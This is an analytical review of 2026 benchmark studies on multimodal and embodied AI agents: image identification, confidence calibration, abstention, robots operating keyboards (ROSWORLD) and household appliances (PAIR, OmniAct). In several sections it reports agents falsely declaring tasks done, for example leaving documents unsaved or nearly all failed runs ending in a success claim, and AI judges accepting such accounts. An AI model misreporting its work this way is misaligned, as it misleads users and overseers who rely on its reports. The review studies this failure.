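One remedy is for the agent to identify the subject before it looks up anything else. *ToolSmith* (2026) generates tools that do this. In one example, an agent that hadn't identified the person in a picture credited a donation to Eric Schmidt, while an agent that used such a tool found the correct year with a single text search. However, the image lookup sometimes returned the wrong person or thing because it looked similar, and the tool then passed this on as an established identity.

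In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) compared agents with and without image lookup. The lookup raised the accuracy of submitted answers by 14 to 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but by only 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognized the image and skipped the lookup. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the four, but when it skipped the lookup, nothing checked whether it had recognized the image correctly.

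### Making the image worse

A system that reported lower confidence when its view was poor would give later steps a useful warning. Researchers can test whether a system does this by degrading an image whose contents they know and comparing the fall in accuracy with the fall in confidence.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested the small model Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photos, each with four possible answers. The model was right 99% of the time on clear photos. On the darkest versions, it was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% across all 19 conditions.

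The probabilities that the model assigned to the words in its answers were more useful. They separated right answers from wrong ones well for most kinds of damage, such as blur and compression, but did little better than chance in the darkest photos. Ferdous therefore recommends checking the image quality before giving the photo to the model.

These internal probabilities can also show that another answer is plausible when the model's stated confidence does not. A map question in *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) highlighted Palau. The model chose Micronesia, stating 100% confidence in it and 0% in Palau. A measure based on the model's word probabilities, which scored each answer separately, gave Micronesia 90% and Palau 80%. An agent with the second set of scores would have had reason to check the map again before searching for facts about Micronesia.

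Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, replaced the model's description of the image with a quite different one, leaving the image, the rest of the reasoning and the answer unchanged. The stated confidence of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, barely changed in about 40% of comparisons. In a version trained to state more accurate confidence, this happened in 82–90% of comparisons. The model still had access to the image, so disregarding a bad description may sometimes have been reasonable. The images came from mathematics problems, and neither experiment involved an agent that searches the web, so both are only suggestive about the leading models.

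Larger systems also do worse on poor photos. All the commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested had lower truthfulness scores on low-quality images, and none scored above 20% on dark photos. The winning entries in a public competition based on CRAG-MM performed fairly consistently across image types, so the drop isn't inevitable.

Wu and colleagues used the most extreme degradation, replacing the image with a blank white one. Of 208 previously correct answers, 206 were no longer correct, which confirms that the tasks depended on the image. The published result doesn't separate agents that reported seeing nothing from those that invented an answer, though that breakdown would be more useful here.

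### Rewarding abstention

In their normal runs, the same four agents attempted 200 tasks each and declined to answer in only four of the 800 runs. They submitted 568 answers, of which about 360 were wrong. Wrong answers were almost twice as common as runs that reached the limit on tool use without an answer, of which there were 194.

In the CRAG-MM results, systems with similar scores can differ greatly in how often they abstain. The last column below gives the share of answered questions that each system got right.

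| System, single questions | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Truthfulness | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B with basic search | 35.3% | 20.8% | 43.9% | −8.6% | 45% |
| Competition winner, same base model | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 19.7% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet with search | 45.7% | 5.8% | 48.5% | −2.8% | 49% |
| Gemini with search | 58.2% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 19.5% | 60% |
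| GPT-5 with search | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 32.2% | 67% |

The winning team and Gemini had almost the same truthfulness, but Gemini gave four times as many wrong answers. The winner used a much smaller model and avoided wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. It was scored on a private set of questions, different from Gemini's, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5 Mini, which Wang and colleagues had told to admit when it wasn't confident, declined 34.1% of questions even with both search tools. A low refusal rate may therefore partly reflect instructions and training, not only an inability to recognize doubt.

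How often an agent should abstain depends on how its answer will be used. Under CRAG-MM's scoring, an agent that is 51% confident does better on average by answering than by abstaining. That may be fine for a question about a flag, but it is a poor standard for a robot that will spend money at whichever branch it names. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* times the reward for a correct one, the agent should answer only when it is more than *k*/(1 + *k*) likely to be right, which is 90% when *k* is 9.

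An agent that declines to answer may have doubted what the object was, or recognized it and failed to find the fact. Rewarding abstention doesn't by itself distinguish these cases, but giving the same agent the correct name would. If it then answered, it had probably been unsure of the object, whereas a second refusal would mean that the difficulty was in the search.

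## A robot that operates a computer: ROSWORLD

A wrong name in a search query can carry an error from a camera to a website. A robot that types on an ordinary keyboard can also pass on an error by hitting the wrong key. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tests this with a simulated robot that works at a simulated desk but operates a real, running computer desktop.

The tasks come from *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks involving websites, desktop programs and files. After each run, a program called an evaluator checks whether the computer is in the state the task required.

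### From camera image to keystroke

The robot has either one arm with a rigid probe or two arms with hands. The probe can press only one key at a time, so it can't type a combination such as Ctrl+S.

In one recorded attempt, the agent meant to press F10, which opens the menu bar in many Linux programs. At the start of each round, the agent receives one camera image of the whole workstation and one overhead image of the keyboard and mouse, along with the robot's joint positions and contact forces. It doesn't receive the positions of the keys, so it had to estimate from the images where F10 was. It then replied with a few small movements, which a controller carried out.

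A simulated key registers a press once something pushes it down 2 mm. When the key comes back up, connecting software sends the keystroke to the desktop. Here the probe came down between F10 and F9 and pushed F9 far enough to register a press, so the desktop received F9. Any effect on the open program then appeared on the simulated monitor, and the agent had to notice it in the next camera image.

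Each round therefore has two handoffs, in which a contact becomes a keystroke and a picture of the screen becomes the basis for the next movement. The first loses information much as the order form did in the street-sign example, because the desktop receives a valid F9 and no sign that the agent was aiming for F10. The agent doesn't get a list of the keys that registered either, so it can discover the mistake only by comparing the screen with what it expected to see.

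### The same task with and without a robot

Ma and colleagues ran five models on 40 tasks, four from each of ten areas such as Chrome, spreadsheets and email. Each model attempted each task once with the probe, once with the hands and once through software, where it saw direct screenshots and sent keyboard and mouse commands as code. The goal, the starting state, the evaluator and the limit of 100 rounds were the same in all three, so the software run shows what the model could do with a clear view and inputs that always arrive.

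The main comparison is retention, the share of a model's software successes that it repeats with the robot:

R = (tasks solved both through software and with the robot) / (tasks solved through software)

GPT-6 Astra solved 39 tasks through software. It solved 22 of those with the probe (56% retention) and 28 with the hands (72% retention).

Retention resembles the earlier term P(physical given digital), but it compares two separate runs of the same task, so a failure in one can't end the other early. If a model solves a task through software but fails it with the robot, the task was not simply too hard for the model.

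The models solved between 31 and 39 tasks through software. With the robot, they did much worse and differed much more:

| Model | Solved with probe | Solved with hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Across all five models, retention averaged 25.9% with the probe and 25.4% with the hands, but these averages don't represent any individual model well. The hands let Astra use key combinations and improved its overall results, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost most of its successes when it had more fingers to control.

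Of the 304 failed robot runs, 275 were on tasks that the same model had solved through software. This share is high partly because Ma and colleagues chose tasks that leading models already handled well and removed any they found unsolvable in their setup. With only one run per condition, some differences are also due to chance. Astra solved one task with the probe after failing it through software.

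The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a physical keyboard and mouse, because the robot runs also replaced clean screenshots with camera images of a monitor, which the robot's arm sometimes blocked. An agent could therefore fail because it misread a menu, even if it pressed the key it intended. Another condition with camera images and software input would help distinguish errors in reading the screen from errors in operating the keyboard and mouse.

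### Missed presses, wrong keys and stray contacts

Scoring only the end state hides how and why agents fail, a criticism Dong (2026) makes of OSWorld in *OSWorld-Pro*. Ma and colleagues therefore also logged each keystroke and which part of the robot touched the key. They classified almost 23,000 attempts to use a key or the mouse.

The most common failure was a missed press, in which the agent tried to press something but the computer received no input. This happened in 27–32% of attempts by the two GPT models and 40–70% by the others. In one case the probe pushed F1 down 1.4 mm, short of the required 2 mm. More often it stopped in the air without touching anything. The hands tended to land in a gap between keys or on the keyboard's case.

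Wrong keys were rarer, at 4–7% of the GPT models' attempts. The rate with the hands was 9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15–19% for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

Some keystrokes came from parts of the robot that the agent wasn't trying to use. When the robot used the probe, its arm or the probe's shaft caused 29–34% of the key presses in runs by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In one step, GLM-5.3-Flash reported a "breakthrough" in tracking the arm while the robot's forearm lay on the keyboard and pressed keys 35 times.

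In another 5–15% of attempts, the right key reached the computer but didn't have the expected effect, because a different window or field was active or the program was in a different state. The agents may have made this more likely by avoiding the mouse, since the effect of a key depends on what is active, while a click goes to a visible spot on the screen. Mouse actions made up 43% of their commands in the software runs but about 5–6% of the inputs that arrived through the robot, and the most common substitution was keys for a click.

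These failures carry different risks for later steps. A missed press sends no input to the computer, and the agent can try again if it notices the screen hasn't changed. A wrong key or a stray forearm changes the computer's state, perhaps outside the part of the screen the agent is watching.

Agents must have recovered from most missed presses. If 30% of presses fail and an agent never retries, it gets ten presses in a row right in only about 3% of runs (0.7^10). Astra missed about 30% of its presses and still solved 70% of the tasks with the hands.

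### When Ctrl+U became Ctrl+Y

In another failure, the agent tried to press Ctrl+U. The left hand held down Ctrl, but the right hand hit Y, which is next to U. The computer received Ctrl+Y, a valid command with a different meaning.

Ma and colleagues don't name the program, but LibreOffice Writer, a word processor among the ten areas, shows what could happen. In Writer, Ctrl+U underlines the selected text and Ctrl+Y restores the last undone change. Suppose the agent is underlining a heading.

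If the agent hasn't undone anything, Ctrl+Y has no effect, so the heading stays plain and the slip looks just like a missed press. An agent that checks the heading will try again and lose only a round or two, but one that doesn't will save the document without the underline and report success.

Suppose the agent had typed a stray word earlier and undone it. Ctrl+Y brings the word back, possibly on a page that isn't visible. The agent sees the heading is still plain, concludes that it missed the key and presses Ctrl+U again. This time the underline appears, but the stray word remains in the document, unnoticed.

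The hand moves the same way in both cases, so the size of a physical slip is a poor predictor of the harm it does. The harm depends on the state of the program and on whether the agent looks in the right place afterwards.

### Mostly stalls

Here is how the 400 robot runs ended:

| Outcome | Probe | Hands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 49 | 47 | 96 |
| Ran out of rounds | 118 | 121 | 239 |
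| Gave up | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| False completion | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Other, such as a refusal | 13 | 9 | 22 |

About 79% of the failures were stalls and 5% were false completions. In 217 of the 239 stalled runs, the agent completed no new step of its software route in the last 20 rounds, and 166 runs included at least three failed attempts in a row at the same target.

This is very different from some software-only tests. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had complete documentation for their tools but relied on outdated experience of using them. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent ended by reporting that the task was done. In one setting, agents that used an old method failed in 183 of the 184 runs where they didn't read the result back, and succeeded in 94 of the 97 where they did.

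The robot agents received something like that check after every round, because the next camera image showed the screen. This probably explains why so many physical slips led to stalls. If a menu hasn't opened, the agent can see that and keeps pressing until its rounds run out.

The screen doesn't show everything, though. In six of the ten false completions that Ma and colleagues examined, the agent had changed the document on screen but never saved or exported it, so the saved file was still the old one.

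It is unclear whether a physical error led to the false results in those six cases. The agent may have tried to save and missed the key, or it may never have tried. Agents that control programs directly also skip this step. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, an agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF chose the PDF option but never clicked the final Save button. ROSWORLD's keystroke logs could separate the two explanations by showing whether the robot tried to save.

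It isn't clear whether using a robot made false completions more frequent. They occurred in 15 of the 400 robot runs, or 3.75%. The 200 software runs had 15 failures in total, but Ma and colleagues don't report how many were false completions. If all of them were, the rate would be 7.5%, twice the robot rate.

A user who is told that a task is done needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful robot run ended with a claim of success, 15 of 111 claims were false, or about 14%. On the same assumption, at most 7.5% of the claims were false for software. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash never solved a task with the robot, so all five of their claims of success were false.

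The mix of failures also seems to change as agents improve. False completions made up 4 of Astra's 29 failures, compared with 5 of 160 for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash together. The counts are small, but this is the pattern to expect if better agents mainly repair the errors they can detect.

Test rules also affect these counts. In ROSWORLD, a run ends when the agent declares the task done. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated sweeping task that continued after such a declaration. Kimi K3 declared the sweeping finished at step 861, then only changed the height of an empty arm until the run ended at step 1,000. Classified by how it ended, this run used up its steps, although the agent had stopped working because it wrongly believed it was done.

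### From the simulation to a real desk

The miss rates may reflect this particular setup more than robots in general. In *See-Control* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm tapped a real phone. The system located the on-screen keyboard's keys once and stored their positions, and it received a direct copy of the phone's screen instead of a camera image. With GPT-4o, a much older model, it completed 61 of 140 single-app tasks and 2 of 15 multi-app tasks. Zhao and colleagues traced the failures mainly to misreading the interface, such as not recognizing a settings button, and not to missing the screen.

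Better control software can also improve a robot's performance without a better model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 after changes that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Similar changes might prevent many missed key presses and the stalls they cause.

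Other features of the simulation make the task easier than at a real desk. The simulated robot freezes while the model generates a reply, and the connecting software preserves the timing of each keystroke, so a delay doesn't turn a short press into a long one. The tasks are also short. Astra's successful software runs took a median of eight rounds, whereas the workflows in *OSWorld2.0*, a harder successor to OSWorld, take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In a longer task, an unnoticed keystroke has more time to affect later steps.

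More rounds would probably have turned few of Astra's stalls into successes. With the hands, it solved 26 tasks by round 80 and only two more by round 100. Nobody knows how many of the stalled runs would eventually have ended in a false claim.

The evaluators can be too strict or too lenient. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that many computer-use evaluators require an exact match. One stray character from a robot's palm could therefore turn a nearly perfect result into a failure. *OSGuard* (2026) adds checks for side effects to OSWorld tasks, such as whether an agent asked to delete YouTube history also deleted the rest of the browsing history. ROSWORLD uses the original evaluators, so some of its 96 successes may include damage from stray keystrokes that the evaluators didn't check for.

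Most people who use such a robot would have no evaluator. Writing reliable ones took more human work than expected, according to XLANG, the group behind OSWorld. The usual substitute is an AI model that reads the record of a run and judges whether it succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on computer tasks. The best was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 69.7% on a set of deliberately hard cases, where calling every run a failure would have done about as well. In two-thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task, and their verdicts depended more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. An unsaved document would be difficult for such a judge to assess, because the last screenshots show the correct text and the agent's account agrees with them.

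## Household robots that also use appliance software: PAIR

The robot in ROSWORLD can operate its computer only through the keyboard and mouse. Many household appliances also accept commands over a home network, so a robot could press the start button on a washing machine or send the same command through the machine's API. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), from Seoul National University, presents a simulated home in which a robot can do both. None of the robots tested finished a task, so the most useful results come from tests that separate the robot's physical skills from its planning.

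### Two ways to operate one appliance

Each simulated appliance has a working control panel and an API, and both act on one shared record of the appliance's state. If the robot presses a lamp's power button, the room gets brighter and the API reports that the lamp is on. If the robot turns the lamp on through the API, the panel changes to match. An API command takes effect after 0.2 seconds, while a button press takes effect immediately.

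The software side comes from *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated smart home without a robot. It follows Matter, an industry standard for how smart devices communicate. The API covers only devices and room conditions such as temperature, so the robot has to use its cameras to find out where a shirt is or whether it is holding the shirt.

To choose realistic tasks, Pyo and colleagues asked people what they would want such a robot to do and kept 1,443 requests. Only 39.6% of these could be completed through APIs alone. From the rest they built 40 tasks. Each includes physical work that software can't do, such as putting plates in a dishwasher or shutting its door, so an agent can't score well by using software alone. Every task also has a purely physical solution, so researchers can run the same task with and without the API and measure how much the API helps.

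### Washing a shirt

One request is "Wash my shirt". If the shirt is on a chair and the washer is closed, the robot has to:

1. Go to the shirt and pick it up.
2. Carry it to the washer and open the door.
3. Put the shirt inside.
4. Close the door.
5. Start the cycle, with the button or through the API.
6. Check the display or the API until the cycle ends.

The agent can look up the washer and read its state through the API at any time. But whether the agent starts it with the button or the API, the washer runs only if it has a load, its door is closed and nothing obstructs it. The API call in step 5 therefore depends on steps 3 and 4, and a useful answer in step 6 depends on step 5.

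This check limits how far some physical errors can spread. If the robot drops the shirt on the way, the washer rejects the start command and the agent receives an error message. But the listed conditions don't include whose shirt is in the drum. A robot that loads the wrong shirt can start a normal cycle, read an accurate countdown and report that the washing is done.

An error message also helps only if the agent responds sensibly. In Pyo and colleagues' runs, 317 API commands returned an error, and in 211 of those cases the planner's next action was to repeat the same command. Some of the commands may have been badly formed, but repeating a command doesn't fix that or a physical problem such as an open washer door.

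### No success in 120 episodes

Pyo and colleagues tested two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Each policy ran in three setups: alone, with a planner that gave it one subtask at a time, and with a planner that could also call the API. The planner was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

Each of these six variants attempted the same 120 episodes, and none completed any of them. The API did help with operating devices:

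| Setup | All subtasks, π0.5 | All subtasks, GR00T | Device operations, π0.5 | Device operations, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 14.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| With planner | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| With planner and API | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.1% | 14.5% |

The tasks average 9.9 subtasks, so a much better robot could also have scored zero. Suppose every task had ten subtasks and a robot had a 60% chance of completing each, about four times the rates in the table. Without repairs, it would finish about 0.6% of tasks (0.6^10) and would have a nearly one-half chance of no success in 120 attempts. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, make the general point that when the success rates of the separate stages already predict almost no complete runs, a total failure is weak evidence about the cause.

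The runs with a planner but no API contained no false completions because the planner never declared a task done. At all 6,397 decision points, it gave the robot another physical instruction. Of 119 navigation and picking subtasks that the robot had completed, the planner judged only nine complete. An agent with this bias will tend to stall even after the robot has completed a subtask.

### Testing subtasks in isolation

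The first diagnostic test skips the early steps. Pyo and colleagues took 100 subtasks (78 device operations and 22 status checks) that an agent could complete through either the panel or the API. They replayed a human demonstration to restore the home to its state at the start of each subtask. For the shirt, the test would begin with the shirt already in the washer and the door closed.

API access raised success from 24% to 47% for both policies. On device operations alone, success rose from 11.5% to 35.9% with π0.5 and from 10.3% to 38.5% with GR00T. The gain was smaller in the end-to-end runs because the robot often failed before it could use the appliance.

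Time limits may also explain part of the difference. Each isolated subtask had a limit of 90 seconds. The limit for end-to-end runs was 1.2 times the average length of a human demonstration, or about 16 seconds per subtask. The policies took a median of 22 to 24 seconds for successful pickups alone.

More than 60% of the device operations failed even when the API was available and the earlier steps were done. Earlier physical errors, such as dropping a shirt, therefore can't account for these failures, and the end-to-end score gives almost no information about them.

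A clean start can also make a subtask easier than it would be in a real run. Peng and colleagues cite *ChainSWE*, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Similarly, a robot might start a washer reliably from a demonstrator's setup but have trouble after parking itself at a bad angle.

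*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that testing a subtask on its own might remove. In one simulated chore, a card visible only in the first picture names the forceps that the surgeon wants to keep, and in the next subtask the robot has to take the other pair. Two of six runs took the wrong pair, one of them with a clean, accurate grip. If researchers ran the second subtask alone and told the model which forceps to take, that error would disappear. They could then conclude that the grasp was easy and the difficulty lay in carrying the fact forward. The evidence here is thin, because four of the five pairs picked up were the curved ones, and the models may have preferred those.

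### A perfect planner or a perfect robot

The other two tests use oracle substitution, one for the planner and one for the robot policy. Pyo and colleagues ran one episode of each task and measured progress, the share of the plan completed before the first subtask that the agent never completed. Progress was 100% when both parts were perfect, which confirms that the tasks are possible.

With a perfect plan, an oracle gave the policy the correct subtasks in order, each only after the previous one was done. In the runs with API access, the oracle also made the API calls.

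| Robot policy | Progress with learned planner | Progress with perfect plan |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no API | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| π0.5, with API | 9.2% | 24.2% |
| GR00T, no API | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| GR00T, with API | 10.0% | 17.2% |

A perfect plan without the API made little difference, so the robot's physical skills limited it more than planning did. Adding the API raised progress, but it remained low because about three quarters of the device operations were still incomplete. The oracle's plan included the right command, but sending it was no use while the shirt was on the floor. In more than 90% of the failed runs with perfect plans and API access, the first subtask the robot never completed was navigation, picking something up or operating a door.

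In the third test, scripted movements carried out every physical subtask the planner requested. The planner still had to choose the right target, order and settings, and nothing corrected a bad request. GPT-6 Luna reached 57.3% progress, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 46.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 34.1%. Qwen had reached only about 10% with the learned policies, so physical failures had hidden both its competence and many of its mistakes.

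Even with a robot that never missed a grasp, the best planner left over 40% of its plan unfinished. A flagship model might do better, since OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the Luna model of an earlier series as its fast, affordable option. However, the robot policies were too weak to finish these tasks whatever the planner did, and the planners had serious faults of their own. These weaknesses are enough to explain the zero without a special difficulty in combining the two sides, such as the integration bottleneck that Hong and colleagues proposed.

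### Errors hidden by earlier failures

An early failure can mask a later error by ending the run before that error can occur. Suppose a planner would choose the wrong washing program in 40% of the runs where it gets that far. If the robot loads the washer in only 5% of 120 runs, the planner reaches that choice six times and makes two or three mistakes. If better hardware and training raise the loading rate to 90%, the same planner makes about 43 mistakes, and a fault that looked negligible becomes the main cause of failure.

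If a robot can't pick up a shirt, it stalls, and its owner finds the shirt on the floor. But if the agent selects the wrong wash program, the washer accepts it without showing an error, and the agent may then report that the wash is finished. Improving the robot could therefore reduce failures overall while increasing the number of false completions.

Masking seems to be common in robot tests. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), 264 tests had a single stage at which agents failed most often, and that stage was the first in 65% of them. Jena and colleagues ran three models on chains of five hospital subtasks, stopping each run at its first failure. All 15 runs completed the first subtask, 8 the second, 4 the third and 2 the fourth. Both remaining runs completed the fifth, which the other 13 never attempted.

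Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) also found direct evidence that planning matters more as the robot improves. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, they tested planners that give commands to a robot policy. With a learned policy, their best system completed 67% of long tasks and a basic version completed 41%. With a scripted policy that carried out short commands almost perfectly, the full system succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of hard tasks, but removing parts such as its memory or its written description of the scene could cut success to nearly zero. The scripted policy ignored any command its software couldn't parse, which probably made it less forgiving than a real policy, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real policies.

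Hu and colleagues also corrupted the signal that told the planner whether a command had been completed. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion did much more damage than false reports of failure, probably because the planner moved on to the next command too soon. PAIR's planner mostly made the less harmful mistake of treating finished subtasks as unfinished. Making it quicker to accept a subtask as done, in order to reduce stalling, could cause it to move on before subtasks are finished.

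Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents on smart-home requests that needed no robot, and the agents still failed, most often when scheduling device commands. In PAIR, an agent usually has to get past a door and grasp an object before anyone can see whether it makes the same mistakes.

### What oracle substitution can't show

Some errors occur only when two imperfect parts work together, so replacing either part removes them. In PAIR, for example, the planner reconsidered its instruction every five seconds, but the policies needed over 20 seconds to pick something up, so the planner could interrupt a grasp that was going well. Without API access, more than 80% of the instructions it replaced had lasted only one five-second interval.

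Neither oracle test includes this conflict. The scripted robot finishes each subtask before the planner decides again, and the perfect planner waits until the subtask is done. Both tests would therefore give the same results if the planner never interrupted a subtask. The interruptions probably had little effect here, since perfect plans without the API barely raised progress. But they would matter a great deal for a robot that could reliably pick up a shirt if given 25 seconds.

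*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a well-trained planner sets sensible goals that an equally well-trained controller can't carry out. The mismatch would not occur if the controller were perfect and could reach those goals, or if the planner were perfect and avoided them.

Correcting one part can even make the whole system worse. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016) studied a program that captioned photos in three stages. It detected words that fit the image, wrote candidate sentences and chose the best one. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first stage wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the second stage gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead.

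They dealt with this by correcting the stages separately and together. Correcting a single stage raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to between 59.3% and 73.6%, depending on the stage, and correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The last stage was the best one to improve, although the designers had expected it to be the first. The same approach in PAIR would mean testing several planners with several robot policies of intermediate skill, as well as with perfect ones.

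Those intermediate versions would need to fail in realistic ways. *PRISM* (2026) tested a household planner on 45 tasks with different kinds of vision. The planner succeeded 74% of the time with perfect vision, 64% when the software hid 40% of the objects at random, and 62% with a real vision model. An object hidden at random may well appear in the next image, but a real model tends to miss the same things repeatedly, so looking again may not help.

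### Choosing between the button and the API

Whether a planner uses the API affects which errors can occur. Pyo and colleagues studied this choice separately by giving models a single request, such as setting a microwave to defrost, along with camera images of the appliance. They varied the distance to the panel and the API's stated delay, then recorded which method the model chose first.

Several models decided whether to use the API mainly based on whether they could read the panel. GPT-6 Luna chose the API in 5% of cases when the panel was 0.45 meters away and in 32–37% when it was two meters or more away. Qwen3.5-9B's use of the API rose from 1% to 17%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the planner in the main experiments, chose it about 30% of the time regardless of distance. Raising the stated delay from 0.4 to 16 seconds had little effect on most models, though Luna's use of the API fell from 31% to 17%.

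Using a close, readable panel can be reasonable, but these robots were bad at pressing buttons and the planners took little account of that. Among the five model configurations given explicit odds, changing the stated chance of success at the panel from 30% to 90% moved the share of API choices by at most 3.7 points. A planner that ignored such a difference would keep sending a robot to the microwave's panel even when it was likely to fail there.

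Gemma 3 4B, a small model, sent API commands to a wrong or invented device identifier in 97% of cases. An appliance API should reject an identifier that doesn't exist, but it could accept a valid command sent to the wrong appliance, just as the hardware store's website accepted an order for the wrong branch.

The API also gave the planner an easy way to check its physical work, but the planner hardly used it. In the main runs, it tried to operate 62 devices by hand, and 57 of them didn't change. It read the device's state through the API before sending an API command in only one of the 62 cases.

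### The small set of demonstrations

The policies' poor physical skills may reflect their limited training more than the abilities of household robots in general. Pyo and colleagues fine-tuned them on 340 human demonstrations, totaling 5.7 hours of robot movement, and acknowledge that this small set probably contributed to the low scores. Of the demonstrations, 120 covered a whole task (three per task) and 220 covered a single skill. One operator took about 100 hours to record them, including failed attempts, because the robot has two arms and the panels require precise presses.

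More demonstrations would improve the robot policy but not the planner, because the 340 demonstrations train only the policy and none includes an API call. With ten times as many, the robot might succeed at loading the washer far more often while the planner remained just as likely to resend a rejected command or choose the wrong setting.

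## Mostly completed tasks that still fail: OmniAct and DevicesWorld

PAIR's robots failed too early to show much about how an error affects later steps. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (Shi, Huai et al., 2026) describes OmniAct, a system for real robots that gets much further. On its hardest tasks, OmniAct completed about 80% of the subtasks but only about half of the whole tasks. Single errors that spoil otherwise good runs would produce such a gap, but errors that never affect later steps would produce one too.

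### Bowls, lights and an umbrella

OmniAct runs on an arm fixed to a table and on a wheeled robot that drives between rooms. Each robot has 20 tasks. Four are purely physical, eight add a connected device or web service, and the remaining eight, at Level 3, combine speech, web services, appliances and physical work. In one Level 3 task, the arm's agent must look up how to organize dishes, set the light to 80% brightness, put the bowls in a basket and report the result. In another, the wheeled robot's agent must check whether it will rain, turn on the entrance light, go to the entrance to see whether the umbrella is still there, and report back.

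Shi and colleagues ran each task three times, and a person judged whether it succeeded. They compared OmniAct with other ways of directing the same robots. These included SayCan, which picks the next skill by weighing how useful and feasible each one seems, and Code as Policy, which writes the whole plan as a program at the start.

| Level 3 tasks | Subtask success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
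| Arm, OmniAct | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Arm, best score from another system | 60.9% | 43.8% (SayCan) |
| Wheeled robot, OmniAct | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Wheeled robot, best score from another system | 57.9% | 37.5% (Code as Policy) |

Each robot attempted eight tasks three times, for only 24 runs, so OmniAct succeeded in 12 runs with the arm and 13 with the wheeled robot. With 12 successes in 24 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 69%, and the uncertainty is larger still because the runs repeat the same few tasks. OmniAct's lead over SayCan is one or two runs. SayCan's 43.8% doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 24, though it would match 7 out of 16.

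### What the gap can show

Shi and colleagues write that the gap between subtask and end-to-end success measures how severely an error at one stage cascades through the rest. This is a natural reading, because when a robot does most of a task and still fails, one bad step seems to be the cause.

But independent errors can produce the same gap. Both example tasks have four parts. If an agent completed each part 80.5% of the time and no error affected any other part, it would complete all four in about 42% of runs (0.805^4). With three parts, it would be about 52%. OmniAct's scores of 50.0% and 54.2% are close to these figures or slightly higher, so error propagation isn't needed to explain them.

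Error propagation can narrow the gap between subtask completion and task success. Suppose a task has four subtasks and half of the runs fail. If each failed run contains one isolated error, the agent completes 87.5% of subtasks, and the gap is 37.5 points. If each failed run instead has an error in the first subtask that ruins the other three, the agent completes only 50% of subtasks, and the gap disappears. When errors propagate, the gap stays wide only if later subtasks still count as correct, for example when a robot looks for the umbrella in the wrong place and then accurately reports what it saw there.

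It is more informative to ask how much of the task the agent completed in the runs that failed. Successful runs complete every subtask, so the totals are enough to work this out:

share completed in failed runs = (subtask success − end-to-end success) / (1 − end-to-end success)

This gives 61% for OmniAct with the arm and 58% with the wheeled robot, compared with at most 30% for SayCan with the arm and at most 33% for Code as Policy with the wheeled robot. The other systems have smaller gaps than OmniAct, but their failures cluster much more within the same runs.

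That fits Shi and colleagues' account of the runs, in which the other systems carried on after a slipped grasp and corrupted the later stages, while OmniAct detected the problem and replanned. But, as with the shopping tasks of Hong and colleagues, differences in task difficulty could also produce the clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that repeated runs of the same task can separate such differences from changes in risk during a task. Shi and colleagues ran each task three times but report only averages, and three runs would be too few to separate the two anyway. Injecting errors would directly test whether an early error corrupts later stages.

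### Return codes and camera checks

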